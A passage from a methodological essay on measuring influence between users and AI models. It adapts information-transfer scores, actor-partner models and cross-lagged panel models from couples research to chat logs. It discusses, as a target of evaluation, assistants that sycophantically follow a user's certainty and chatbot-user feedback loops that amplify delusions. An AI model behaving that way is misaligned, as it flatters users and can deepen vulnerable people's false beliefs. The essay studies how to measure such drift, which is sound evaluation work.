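To get the first term, the researchers have a language model read the whole transcript and compute the probability of each token in X's new message. For the second, they leave the transcript as it is but block the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, from X's new message to Y's recent ones. They mask Y's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would also change how the model processes everything that comes later. Some of Y's content can still affect the prediction, because X's earlier messages stay visible and the model processed those with Y's messages in view. This would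 tend to make the score too low.

Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Transfer averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. Given the persuader's messages, each of the persuadee's tokens was about 3.2 times as probable on average, while the persuadee's messages made the persuader's tokens less than 4% more probable. Two other scoring models gave similarly lopsided results.

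Some of this gap may come from the order of speaking. If the persuader opens the conversation, masking the persuader leaves the model with no context for predicting the persuadee's first answer and very little for the next few. Goodall and colleagues did not control for this in the charity data. In a separate experiment with synthetic debates, they varied who spoke first and excluded the first five turns, and the averages in every direction fell between 0.45 and 0.54.

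### Why predictability is not persuasion

If an assistant asks, "Did your sister call back?", the user's answer will probably mention the sister and the call. The question makes the answer much easier to predict without changing the user's beliefs. A user who rejects a claim by repeating its wording is also predictable, while one who adopts the assistant's view without saying so and later explains it in different words may be much harder to predict.

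The charity data support this. Transfer from the persuader did not predict whether the persuadee gave money (p = .84). It was also lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story. Goodall and colleagues think this is because such stories add little that helps predict the next answer, and they do not conclude that the stories failed to persuade.

Goodall and colleagues also scored 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change. Transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the 110 high-quality ones. They attribute the difference to poor therapists steering the conversation and good ones following the client. That is plausible, but poor therapists may also ask more questions that invite one-word answers, and the comparison did not adjust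 for answer length.

The score is an average per token, so it depends on message length. Suppose a message makes the opening words of the next message easier to predict, by 20 bits in total, and does not help predict the rest. In Chen and colleagues' data, the median user message had 18 tokens and the median assistant reply had 271. At those lengths, the same 20 bits would give 1.11 bits per token from assistant to user and 0.07 from user to assistant.

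Long replies alone can therefore make the two measures give contradictory results on the same transcripts. They lower the user's convergence score, which makes the assistant seem to do most of the adapting, but they also dilute the transfer from user to assistant, which makes the assistant seem to do most of the influencing. Reporting total bits per message alongside bits per token would at least expose the problem.

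### When a language model scores model-written text

Goodall and colleagues suggest using their measure on conversations between people and AI, but their three tests on dialogue used either human conversations or entirely synthetic ones. When a person talks with an AI, the scoring model may suit one side's writing better than the other's.

Model-written text is usually easier for a language model to predict than human writing, so adding the other party's messages as context can improve the prediction less. If a token in the assistant's reply already has a probability of 0.8 without the user's messages, those messages can add at most 0.32 bits, while a token in the user's message with a probability of 0.05 without the assistant's messages could gain up to 4.3 bits. The user's influence on the assistant would look small even if the assistant followed the user closely.

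The bias can also run the other way. A scoring model that resembles the assistant may draw on the user's messages much as the assistant did, which would raise the transfer from user to assistant. For their synthetic debates, Goodall and colleagues used a Meta model to score text from an OpenAI model, and argue that this largely avoids circularity. It probably helps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may have similar tendencies. Goodall and colleagues also warn that numbers from different scoring models are not comparable. On the charity conversations, one model gave 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and another gave 2.61.

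Even with a perfect scoring model, a common cause such as the topic could make one side's words predictable from the other's. To estimate how much such causes contribute to a score, an evaluator can replace the assistant's replies with replies of similar length from other conversations on the same topic and rerun the whole calculation. The substituted replies had no influence on this user, so any transfer measured with them is a baseline to subtract. The evaluator should do the same with the user's messages, because the baseline may differ between the two directions.

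## The actor-partner model adapted to a user and an assistant

An evaluator can account for both sides' earlier messages by using the actor-partner interdependence model, which psychologists developed for couples and other pairs. It estimates self-influence and cross-influence together, for both members. In *Dyadic Data Analysis*, Kenny, Kashy and Cook (2006) explain why pairs need their own kind of analysis. In their example, Harry ticks a box to show how much he likes Sally. Researchers tend to treat his answer as a fact about Harry, although it also depends on Sally. Similarly, a warmth score for an assistant's reply depends partly on the user.

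### Two equations for each pair

The basic model needs two measurements from each member, such as a score early in a conversation and another late in it. In the form that Liu (2025), in *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, gives for any pair, the equations for a user and an assistant would be

user's late score = constant + *a* × user's early score + *p* × assistant's early score + error

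assistant's late score = constant + *b* × assistant's early score + *q* × user's early score + error.

The actor effects *a* and *b* measure how much the user and the assistant each influence themselves. The partner effect *p* measures the assistant's influence on the user, and *q* measures the user's influence on the assistant. Suppose *a* is .6 and *p* is .3. If two users have equally certain assistants but one user starts a point more certain, that user should end .6 points more certain. If the users start equally certain but one has an assistant that is a point more certain, that user should end .3 points more certain.

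The model lets the two errors correlate. Ledermann, Macho and Kenny, in *Assessing Mediation in Dyadic Data Using the Actor-Partner Interdependence Model*, attribute such a correlation to unmeasured common causes. If a user and an assistant both end up more certain than the equations predict, the topic may have affected both. Including the correlation keeps an evaluator from treating two scores from one conversation as independent evidence. It does not make *p* and *q* causal, because a common cause such as lost sleep can still distort them.

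The model also depends on whether the two members have different roles. *Perceived maternal disapproval of friends* (Kaniušonytė, Žukauskienė and colleagues, 2022) studied 142 pairs of school friends. Nothing determines which child is "friend 1", so the study required the effects, means and variances to be the same for both friends. Two copies of one language model talking under identical instructions would need the same constraints. A user and an assistant have distinct roles, so all four effects can differ. An evaluator can still test whether *p* equals *q* if both sides' scores are on a common scale.

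### The ratio of partner to actor effect

Ledermann and colleagues compare the two influences on one person with a ratio, *k*, the partner effect divided by the actor effect. For the user *k* is *p*/*a*, and for the assistant it is *q*/*b*. Certain values of *k* correspond to patterns named in research on couples.

| Pattern | *k* | What it would mean for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-only | 0 | Later certainty depends on the user's own earlier certainty and not on the assistant's |
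| Couple | 1 | The assistant's earlier certainty matters as much as the user's own |
| Contrast | −1 | The two matter equally, but the user moves away from the assistant |
| Partner-only | Undefined, because *a* is 0 | Later certainty depends only on the assistant's |

The pattern of influence within a pair can differ from one property to another. In data from 319 married couples, Ledermann and colleagues found that feeling unable to cope predicted a person's own depressive symptoms but not their spouse's. A person's depressive symptoms, however, predicted lower marital satisfaction in both spouses. An assistant might likewise affect a user's mood but not the user's politics.

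To test for a pattern, the researchers re-estimate *k* on thousands of random resamples of the couples and take the range that contains 95% of the results. They accept the actor-only pattern if this range includes 0 but neither 1 nor −1. This rule is risky for safety evaluations because a range from −.05 to .55 would count as actor-only, even though it also includes a *k* of .25, which can matter a great deal over a long conversation.

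### From one exchange to the next

A long conversation provides many scores for each side, so an evaluator can predict each side's next score from both sides' last scores. Hou, Chen and Yu (2024), in *The Longitudinal Dyadic Associations Between Social Participation and Cognitive Function*, fitted a model of this kind to four waves of survey data from 1,706 older Chinese couples. In the model, each spouse's cognitive score depended on both spouses' previous scores and on how socially active each was. Husbands' average social activity over the years predicted their wives' cognition, but changes in it from one wave to the next did not, so stable differences between couples may explain the result.

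For a user and an assistant, the equations become

*U*(*t*+1) = *a* × *U*(*t*) + *p* × *A*(*t*) + error

*A*(*t*+1) = *b* × *A*(*t*) + *q* × *U*(*t*) + error,

where *U*(*t*) and *A*(*t*) are the distances of the user and the assistant at exchange *t* from their steady levels, the scores at which both would stay if nothing disturbed them.

Suppose self-influence is .8 for both the user and the assistant, and a bad night leaves the user 1 point above their steady level while the assistant is still at its own. With *p* = .1 and *q* = .3, the user's next score is .8 × 1 + .1 × 0 = .8, and the assistant's is .8 × 0 + .3 × 1 = .3. The middle columns below show the results of repeating this calculation without further disturbances. The last two columns show the results for *p* = .2.

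| Exchanges later | User (*p* = .1, *q* = .3) | Assistant (*p* = .1, *q* = .3) | User (*p* = .2, *q* = .3) | Assistant (*p* = .2, *q* = .3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 2.90 | 3.55 |

After five exchanges, the two conversations look similar. In both, the user has calmed down somewhat and the assistant has picked up much of the user's certainty. By the fortieth exchange, the disturbance has mostly faded in one conversation and nearly tripled in the other. A test conversation of five or ten exchanges could easily be too short to show the difference.

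### When a disturbance grows

If both cross-influences are positive and both self-influences lie between 0 and 1, deviations grow when

*p* × *q* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

If self-influence is .8 on both sides, the threshold for the product of the cross-influences is (1 − .8) × (1 − .8) = .04. The disturbance fades if the cross-influences are .1 and .3, since their product is .03, but grows if they are .2 and .3, since their product is .06.

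The condition comes from research on marriage. *Mathematics of marital conflict* (Cook, Tyson and colleagues) models spouses' emotions during an argument using the level each spouse's emotions would settle at without the other's influence, how strongly those emotions persist, and how much each spouse affects the other. *Time Delays and the Gottman, Murray et al. Model of Marital Interactions* (Foryś, 2016) analyses when such a couple returns to a steady state after a disturbance. *Love Dynamics* (Rinaldi, 1996) derives an equivalent condition for feelings that change continuously, with each partner's rate of forgetting replacing 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*.

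Holding one side constant shows why the threshold exists. If the assistant stayed 1 point above its steady level indefinitely, the user would eventually settle *p*/(1 − *a*) points above theirs. With *p* = .2 and *a* = .8, that is a full point, even though *k* is only .25, because the user retains most of each reply's small effect when the next reply arrives. If the user stayed 1 point high, the assistant would settle *q*/(1 − *b*) = .3/.2 = 1.5 points high. The product of the two responses is 1.5, and any product above 1 means that a deviation grows after passing through both sides. With *p* = .1, the product is .75.

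Amplification in this model therefore depends on both the user and the assistant. Either side alone would recover, since each keeps only 80% of its deviation from one exchange to the next. The user with *p* = .2 would also recover with an assistant that followed users less closely, such as one with *q* = .1. An evaluation that measures only the assistant's sycophancy, or only the user's susceptibility, can't show whether the two would escalate together.

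The condition depends on the product of the two cross-influences, so halving either one has the same effect on whether the disturbance grows. If the disturbance began with the user, as in the table, the user's whole path is also the same whichever one is halved. But if it began with the assistant, perhaps with an unprompted suggestion that colleagues are plotting, halving *p* leaves the user half as far from their steady level as halving *q* does. Developers have more direct control over *q*, since they can train an assistant to hold its position. To reduce *p*, they could have the assistant show its uncertainty or send the user to other sources, but the result depends on how the user responds.

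Reducing self-influence also helps. If the assistant's self-influence fell from .8 to .6, perhaps because it relied less on its own earlier replies, the threshold would rise to .2 × .4 = .08 and the deviations in the growing conversation would fade. A user who holds firmly to whatever they last believed lowers the threshold. With a user self-influence of .95, it is only .05 × .2 = .01, and even cross-influences of .1 and .3 make deviations grow.

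A negative *q* represents an assistant that pushes back, becoming more sceptical as the user becomes more certain. If *p* is positive, the product is negative and, at any realistic strength, deviations fade. But some users may become more certain when contradicted, which would make *p* negative as well. Values of −.2 and −.3 multiply to .06, so the two sides push each other apart as fast as the agreeable pair escalated together.

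The condition describes only how a small disturbance begins to develop. Rinaldi calls unlimited growth of feelings unrealistic and suggests that reactions level off as feelings strengthen. Scores on a stance scale from −3 to +3 must also level off. Rinaldi also shows that recovery time grows without limit as a couple approaches the threshold. In the example above, a deviation eventually halves about every 26 exchanges when the product is .03, but only about every 275 when it is .039. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, the slower recovery would be hard to tell from a permanent change.

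Small errors in estimating self-influence can also reverse the conclusion about whether a conversation grows or fades. If the true value for both the user and the assistant were .85 instead of .8, the threshold would be .0225, and the fading conversation would grow. If it were .75, the threshold would be .0625, and the growing conversation would fade. Evaluators should therefore report the probability that a pair exceeds the threshold, as well as whether the best estimates do.

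### Equations for alternating turns

No published study appears to have fitted the actor-partner model to people and chatbots or robots, so applying it to a user and an assistant is a proposal, not an established method. Mehta and colleagues estimated the same four paths, but with a different model in which influence builds up and fades. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) predicted the emotional tone of each chatbot turn from the user's preceding turn. This estimates *q*, but the analysis left out the chatbot's own earlier tone and had no equation for the user. *Emotional Coregulation in Close Relationships with AI Agents* (2026) asked 48 users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, about shared emotions, but relied on the users' reports for both sides. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) reported that most research on human-robot trust had looked only at how people respond to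 a robot's reliability and performance.

The equations need one change before they fit a chat. Surveys of couples usually measure both spouses at the same time, but a user and an assistant take turns. When the assistant replies, it has already received the user's message from the same exchange. If the user writes first, the equations are

*A*(*t*) = *b* × *A*(*t*−1) + *q* × *U*(*t*) + error

*U*(*t*+1) = *a* × *U*(*t*) + *p* × *A*(*t*) + error.

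The marriage model that Foryś analysed has the same structure, with the wife speaking first in each round. Foryś proved that, when the product of the cross-influences is not negative, deviations grow under the same condition whether the second speaker reacts to the current round or the previous one. The timing affects only the speed. With *p* = .2 and *q* = .3, deviations eventually grow by about 5.1% per exchange when the sides alternate, compared with 4.5% when they move simultaneously.

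Using the simultaneous equations on a chat would, however, give misleading estimates of who influences whom. Suppose the alternating equations are correct, with self-influence of .8, *p* = .2 and *q* = .3. An evaluator who predicts each reply from the previous exchange misses the user's latest message and captures only the part of it that the previous exchange predicts. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

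*A*(*t*) = (*b* + *pq*) × *A*(*t*−1) + *aq* × *U*(*t*−1) + error.

The evaluator would estimate the assistant's self-influence at .86 instead of .8 and the user's influence on it at .24 instead of .3. The rest of the user's influence would appear as a correlation between the two errors, which looks like the effect of a common cause. The user's influence would be underestimated more if the user's messages varied more. With *a* = .3, the evaluator would estimate *q* at .09 instead of .3. The predicted growth rate would still be right, because the two sets of equations describe the same conversation, but the evaluator would attribute drift to the assistant that the user had caused.

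The first reply also needs separate treatment, because it has no earlier reply to build on and showed the largest adjustment in Chen and colleagues' data. An evaluator can give this reply its own constant and *q*, and use the equations above from the second reply onwards.

### An assistant that evaluators can set, copy and reset

Researchers who study couples can rarely control how a spouse behaves, so they rely on strong assumptions. *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (Hait, 2026) sets out the conditions under which actor and partner effects can count as causal. Each pair must be unaffected by the others, the equations must have the right form, and the measured history must include every common cause that could distort the comparison. Every relevant combination of the two members' states must also be possible. Hait applied these conditions to retirement and depression in 2,400 American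 couples and found that both spouses retired during the study period in only a few couples, which made the estimates unstable.

Chats with an agreeable assistant have a similar gap. Suppose users endorse a delusion in 20% of exchanges and assistants in 30%. If the two were independent, the user alone would endorse it in .2 × .7 = 14% of exchanges. But if the assistant often copies the user, so that both endorse it in 16%, the user alone endorses it in just 4%. Those are the exchanges that show what happens when a user endorses a delusion and the assistant doesn't. An analyst who weights exchanges by how rare they are, but models each side separately, would use 14% where the true figure is 4%. In Hait's simulations, this kind of mistake could reverse the sign of the partner effect.

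An evaluator can fill the gap by randomising whether the assistant agrees or expresses doubt after a given message. The user's lack of sleep then cannot explain why one group of users received more sober replies. For the assistant's equation, the evaluator can also copy the conversation, make the user's latest message 1 point more certain in one copy, and generate many replies to each version. If the average reply becomes .3 points more certain, *q* is .3. No comparable test exists for *a* and *p*, because a person can't answer the same message twice as if for the first time.

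Resetting also helps keep pairs independent. A therapist learns from one client and may treat the next one differently, whereas an assistant without shared memory starts each conversation in the same state. This is no longer true if the product carries memories between chats, or if the company retrains the model on users' conversations during the study.

Unlike a husband's influence on his wife, an assistant's *q* depends partly on settings that people choose, including its system prompt, memory and model version. An estimate may therefore not hold under other settings. For example, instructing the assistant to keep its opinions under pressure could lower *q*. Evaluators should report these settings with every estimate and measure again when they change.

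### One assistant with many users

In a sample of couples, each spouse usually belongs to one pair. An assistant may talk to every user in the study, so any quirk it has affects all the pairs. Psychologists call this a one-with-many design, which is common in therapy research, where one therapist sees several clients. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* describes a recent study that avoided the problem by recruiting 54 therapists with one client each. An evaluator can't do the same with hundreds of users, because there aren't hundreds of independently developed assistants.

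How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Five hundred users of one assistant can support a precise estimate for that assistant, but they provide much less information about assistants in general. If 5% of the variation in users' final scores comes from which assistant they used, 500 users of a single assistant provide only about as much information about the average across all assistants as 19 independent pairs. The equivalent is 84 pairs with 100 users on each of five assistants, and 227 with 25 users on each of twenty. These figures are optimistic because they treat the assistants as a random sample, when companies train them on similar text by similar methods. Creating several assistants by changing one model's system prompt doesn't solve the problem, because they all share that model's quirks.

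Using several assistants also helps explain why one user moves more than another. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* points out that when each client sees only one therapist, researchers can't separate the client's general tendencies from what is specific to that relationship. The same applies to susceptibility. Suppose these are the true values of *p* for two users.

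| | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | .30 | .10 |
| Ben | .10 | .10 |

If Ana and Ben talked only to Assistant 1, Ana would seem three times as easily influenced as Ben. Conversations with Assistant 2, where she responds no more strongly than Ben, would show that her unusually strong response is specific to Assistant 1.

*Studying Psychotherapy Using the One-With-Many Design* found that when 65 therapists and their 227 clients rated their working relationships, the ratings depended largely on the particular pairing, and clients of the same therapist agreed little. The ratings didn't measure influence, but if influence varies in a similar way, averages could hide the pairs most at risk. Suppose *q* is .2, self-influence is .8 on both sides, and half of users have a *p* of .05 while the other half have .25. With the average *p* of .15, the product *pq* is .03, below the threshold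 of .04, but for the more susceptible half it is .05, so their deviations grow.

An evaluator can separate a user's general susceptibility from their reaction to one assistant only if the user talks to at least two. Each user should preferably talk to each assistant more than once, so that one unusual conversation isn't mistaken for an effect of that particular pairing. The evaluator can reset the assistants between conversations but not the user, who may carry a view acquired from the first assistant into a conversation with the second. Randomising the order spreads this carry-over evenly across the assistants, and a gap of some days may reduce it.

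## Cross-lagged models and the problem of stable differences

The actor-partner equations for a chat use each side's distance from its own steady level. An evaluator can't observe that level, because a transcript yields only scores. The simplest workaround is to use each score's distance from the average across all the conversations in the study. This turns the equations into what psychologists call a cross-lagged panel model, which can show influence between a user and an assistant even when neither affects the other.

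### What the model compares

The equation for the user is

user's next score = *a* × user's last score + *p* × assistant's last score + error,

and the assistant has one of the same form. The cross-lagged effect here is *p*. It describes how far the next scores of two users differ when their own last scores were equal but their assistants' were a point apart. Since the two users started from the same score, researchers usually read the difference as influence.

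*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in medical and psychology journals, in which more than 90% of the models for two-way effects were cross-lagged models. The cross-lagged model became popular partly because it improves on the older practice of comparing raw correlations, which ignores where each person started. But two users with the same last score may still differ greatly in stable ways.

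### False influence in a worked example

Suppose a company offers a bold persona and a cautious one, and bold users tend to choose the bold persona. Each user and each persona has a steady level of certainty, either 1 point above the average or 1 point below it, and the two levels match in 75% of conversations. Each message scores 1 point above or below its writer's level at random, so every score is −2, 0 or +2 relative to the average. Neither side influences the other during the conversation.

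A user who scores 0 could be a bold user writing a subdued message or a cautious user writing an emphatic one. If the assistant's last score was +2, its persona must be the bold one, so there is a 75% chance that the user is bold too. The user's expected next score is then .75 × 1 + .25 × (−1) = +.5. If the assistant scored −2, the user's expected next score is −.5. Among users with the same last score, those who received the most certain replies therefore score a full point higher next time, on average, than those who received the least certain. This gap appears even though the replies had no effect on the users, because the replies are correlated with which kind of user is writing.

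Across all users, the model would estimate self-influence at .47 and cross-influence at .13 for both sides, even though all four true values are 0. A larger sample would only make these false estimates look more convincing. With two consecutive exchanges from each of 500 conversations, the cross-influence estimate would be more than three standard errors from 0.

Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derives the general formula:

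estimated effects = (Ω + *FK*)(Ω + *K*)⁻¹.

*F* is the table of true effects, Ω contains the variances and covariances of the stable levels, and *K* contains those of the temporary departures from them. Setting *F* to 0 gives the .47 and .13 above. The formula also implies that an estimate can have the wrong sign. If each extra point of certainty in a reply lowered the user's next score by .1, the estimated effect would be an increase of .08.

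### Giving each side its own average

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that separates stable differences from changes over time. It splits each score into three parts:

user's score = average at exchange *t* + user's stable difference + *U*(*t*)

assistant's score = average at exchange *t* + assistant's stable difference + *A*(*t*).

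The random intercepts represent the stable differences. Influence can pass only between the temporary departures, *U* and *A*, which follow the alternating equations given earlier for a chat, with the same *a*, *b*, *p* and *q*.

The two intercepts must be free to correlate, as Speyer, Ushakova and colleagues (2022) explain in *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation*. Otherwise the link between bold users and bold personas would distort *p* and *q*.

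The model can separate the two because influence passed from message to message fades as the messages get further apart, while a stable difference does not. In the persona example, a user's message would correlate with earlier messages as follows.

| Exchanges apart | With the user's own earlier message: actual | Older model's prediction | With the assistant's earlier reply: actual | Older model's prediction |
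|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 | .25 | .25 |
| 2 | .50 | .26 | .25 | .18 |
| 3 | .50 | .14 | .25 | .12 |
| 5 | .50 | .04 | .25 | .04 |

The older model matches the first row perfectly but not the rows after it. The random-intercept model attributes the constant .50 and .25 to stable differences, which leaves nothing for *U* and *A* to explain, so all four estimates of influence fall to 0.

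The random-intercept model needs at least three occasions, because with only two an evaluator has just the first row. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who reported more intensive chatbot use in the first survey reported more companionship use and more self-disclosure in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these forms of engagement reinforce one another. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if some people were consistently keener on chatbots than others, and two surveys can't rule this out.

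Even three occasions are not always enough. Cao proves that when the effects stay constant over time, the model has a unique solution unless the matrix *I* − *F* has no inverse. For a user and an assistant, that happens exactly when *p* × *q* = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*), which is the threshold between disturbances that fade and disturbances that grow. At the threshold, part of a disturbance never fades, so it looks like a stable difference. Estimates are likely to be least precise for pairs near the threshold, and these pairs are among those evaluators most need to identify.

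An evaluator must also decide whether to give each user or each conversation its own average, or intercept. With one intercept per user, someone who discusses a suspected plot on some days and train times on others will appear to fluctuate together with the assistant simply because the topic changed. An intercept for each conversation removes the effect of topic, provided the topic stays the same throughout the conversation.

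### What the correction did to a study of couples

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults*, applied both approaches to 7,759 couples. The spouses had reported their depressive symptoms every two or three years for up to 16 years.

| | China | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 3,532 | 2,332 | 1,895 |
| Significant partner effects without random intercepts | 7 of 8 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 16 |
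| Correlation between the spouses' stable levels | .52 | .31 | .42 |
| Husband's effect on wife with random intercepts | .007 | .028 | .064 |
| Wife's effect on husband with random intercepts | .022 | .014 | .026 |

China had the most consistent evidence of influence in the actor-partner model. Once Miao and colleagues removed stable similarity, however, neither Chinese effect was distinguishable from 0, and only the English effects were significant. When they handled missing answers differently, the American effects became significant too (.061 and .044), but the Chinese effects did not. The older cross-lagged model also fitted the data poorly in all three countries.

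Miao and colleagues conclude that older couples share depressive symptoms mostly because similar people marry and then live through the same circumstances, rather than because they depress each other in real time. The data support the first claim better than the second. Surveys two years apart would miss a low mood that passes between spouses and lifts within a month. Stable similarity could also result from influence before the study began. If a wife's pessimism made her husband more depressed during the first ten years of marriage, the model would count the result as a stable difference.

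The same could happen with a chatbot. If a user adopted an assistant's view months before the logs begin, or in the opening exchanges of a very long conversation, most of the recorded messages would reflect the new view. The random intercept would absorb much of the drift the evaluator wanted to explain.

### The dispute over the older model

In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) used simulations to show that, under realistic assumptions, the older model is very likely to find effects that don't exist and sometimes underestimates real ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested this on real data. The study picked random pairs of variables from a large survey, requiring only a correlation between .20 and .70, and found significant "effects" in 98% of them. The median effect was larger than the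 published median. Some of the pairs may have influenced each other, but a test that is positive for 98% of pairs does little to show which ones.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that random intercepts are only one way to deal with such differences, and that it is often reasonable to measure the likely causes and adjust for them instead. Random intercepts also require assumptions, such as that each person's level stays fixed and is unrelated to the temporary departures from it.

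Adjustment is hard to trust for couples because nobody can list everything that makes two spouses alike. It is more promising for chats because evaluators can record how the assistant was set up. In the persona example, adding the persona to the equations would reduce the false cross-influence to 0 in both directions, since the assistant's last score would no longer contain extra information about the user. The user's self-influence would still be estimated at .43, although its true value is 0. Adjustment works less well if the assistant's level also depends on things the evaluator hasn't recorded, such as memories from earlier chats.

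Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, notes that defenders of the older model care about long-lasting differences between people, which random intercepts keep out of the estimate. Comparing different people can give a very different answer from following changes within one person. In an example that Usami cites, hard exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, although people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks.

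Researchers can use the random-intercept model to test whether a user becomes more certain than usual after a reply that is more certain than usual for that assistant. A company choosing a persona instead wants to know whether users would end up more certain with the bold persona than with the cautious one. The random-intercept model can't show this because it estimates effects only from departures from an average. If a persona flatters the user equally in every reply, there are no such departures, so the model can't estimate the effect of the flattery. The older model does use differences between personas, but it can't separate a persona's effect from differences between the users who choose each one. The company would learn more by assigning personas at random.

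### Effects within the same exchange

Surveys leave the order of events unclear. If people report their self-esteem and depression on the same day, either could have affected the other since the last survey. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, compared six models for two variables measured three times. Some allow effects only from one occasion to the next, while others allow them within an occasion, in one or both directions. All six fit the data equally well, so researchers cannot tell from the data which is right.

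Muthén and Asparouhov reanalysed data from 663 adults surveyed five times at two-month intervals. The standard random-intercept model found a small effect of depression on later self-esteem, about −.1 in standardised units. When they also allowed effects within the same occasion, this effect remained, but a much larger effect of self-esteem on depression appeared, about −.4. They argue that panel data often support conclusions about the direction of an effect but rarely about its timing.

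In a chat, a reply can't influence the message it answers, so within an exchange that the user starts, influence can run only from user to assistant. This also holds when a language model plays the user, but the size of the influence may differ. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to language models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users' feedback dynamics differed from those of the real people, so estimates of *p* from simulated users may not hold for human ones.

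Knowing the order of the messages doesn't rule out a common cause within the exchange. Survey models can leave its effect in the correlation between the two errors, but in the chat equations *q* absorbs that correlation. If a user pastes in an angry article and both sides then sound angrier, the model attributes the assistant's change to the user's anger. A user's sleepless night isn't a common cause in this sense, because the assistant can learn of it only from what the user writes. If the reply changes as a result, the user's message did influence it, even if the score missed the relevant wording.

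The advantage also disappears if the evaluator averages the scores over a session. The two averages cover the same period, so the order is as unclear as in a survey.

### Turn, session or month

A cross-lagged effect can be interpreted only with its lag, the time between the two measurements. The pair from the actor-partner example whose disturbances fade has self-influence of .8 on both sides, *p* = .1 and *q* = .3. If the assistant becomes 1 point more certain than usual, the user's next message rises by .10 points. After seven exchanges the rise has grown to .24, because the user and assistant keep influencing each other. It falls to .07 after 50 exchanges and .02 after 100. Four evaluators who studied this pair at these four lags could all estimate the effect correctly and still disagree about whether the assistant's influence is modest, large or negligible.

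The lag can affect which side seems more influential. In the logs of people with delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that the user's influence on the chatbot was larger at first, but the chatbot's influence on the user was larger after about two further turns by the side being influenced. The cross-lagged equations can't reproduce this change because they keep the ratio between the two cross-influences the same at every lag. Capturing it requires a model in which each kind of influence fades at its own rate.

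Each choice of lag suits a different question.

| Lag | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | How each message responds to the one before | The response may vanish by the next message |
| One session | Whether a change survives a break | The order within the session is lost |
| Several months | Whether habits and wellbeing change | Much else happens in between |

Hamaker urges researchers to think more deliberately about the timescale on which a process works. A lag of one exchange is rarely enough alone to study drift, because drift is a lasting change and a user may echo a reply without being persuaded by it. Measuring lags in exchanges also treats a reply sent after ten seconds the same as one sent after a night's sleep. Any carry-over between sessions must come from the user unless the assistant has a memory of earlier chats.

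### Chatbot use and loneliness over a year

The longest lags come from surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study used four surveys, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four. The surveys measured how often people used chatbots socially, not what the chatbots wrote, so the study concerns the effects of a habit rather than of particular replies.

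Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. Using a single question about emotional isolation, they found that lonelier people used chatbots more four months later and that heavier users became lonelier. Using a broader measure of social connection, they found that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

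In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects passing feelings of isolation more than a person's stable self-image. This is plausible, and the broader measure was at least able to change, since Hedrih reports that it tended to fall after a breakup.

A less interesting explanation is possible, depending on the statistical model. Four surveys are enough for random intercepts, but the paper's abstract, the Association's article and Hedrih's article do not name the model. Without random intercepts, the same pattern could appear even if chatbot use and loneliness had no effect on each other. Suppose that lonelier people consistently use chatbots somewhat more, with a correlation of .3 between the stable levels, and that chatbot use varies as much within people over time as between them. With both loneliness measures scored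 so that higher means lonelier, the older model would then produce these false effects.

| Loneliness measure | Use on later loneliness | Loneliness on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuates as much as chatbot use | .08 | .08 |
| Fluctuates a fifth as much | .03 | .13 |

When loneliness scores are stable, a person's last score already shows how lonely they generally are, so chatbot use adds little to predicting the next one. Chatbot use remains erratic, so the loneliness score still helps predict it. A single question probably also contains more random error than a longer scale, which would make it fluctuate more. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* attributes several published effects to a similar combination of unreliable measurement and a general association between the two variables.

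If Folk and Dunn did use random intercepts, stable differences can't explain their results, and Dunn's account becomes more convincing. Causes that change over time would still be a concern. The surveys covered some of these, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, but people could also become lonelier for reasons the surveys didn't cover. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

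## A model of influence that builds up and fades

Mehta and colleagues built a model in which each kind of influence fades at its own rate, which the cross-lagged equations do not allow. They fitted it to the chat logs of 19 people who had delusional episodes, and describe the result as the first quantitative evidence that people and chatbots can form feedback loops of delusion.

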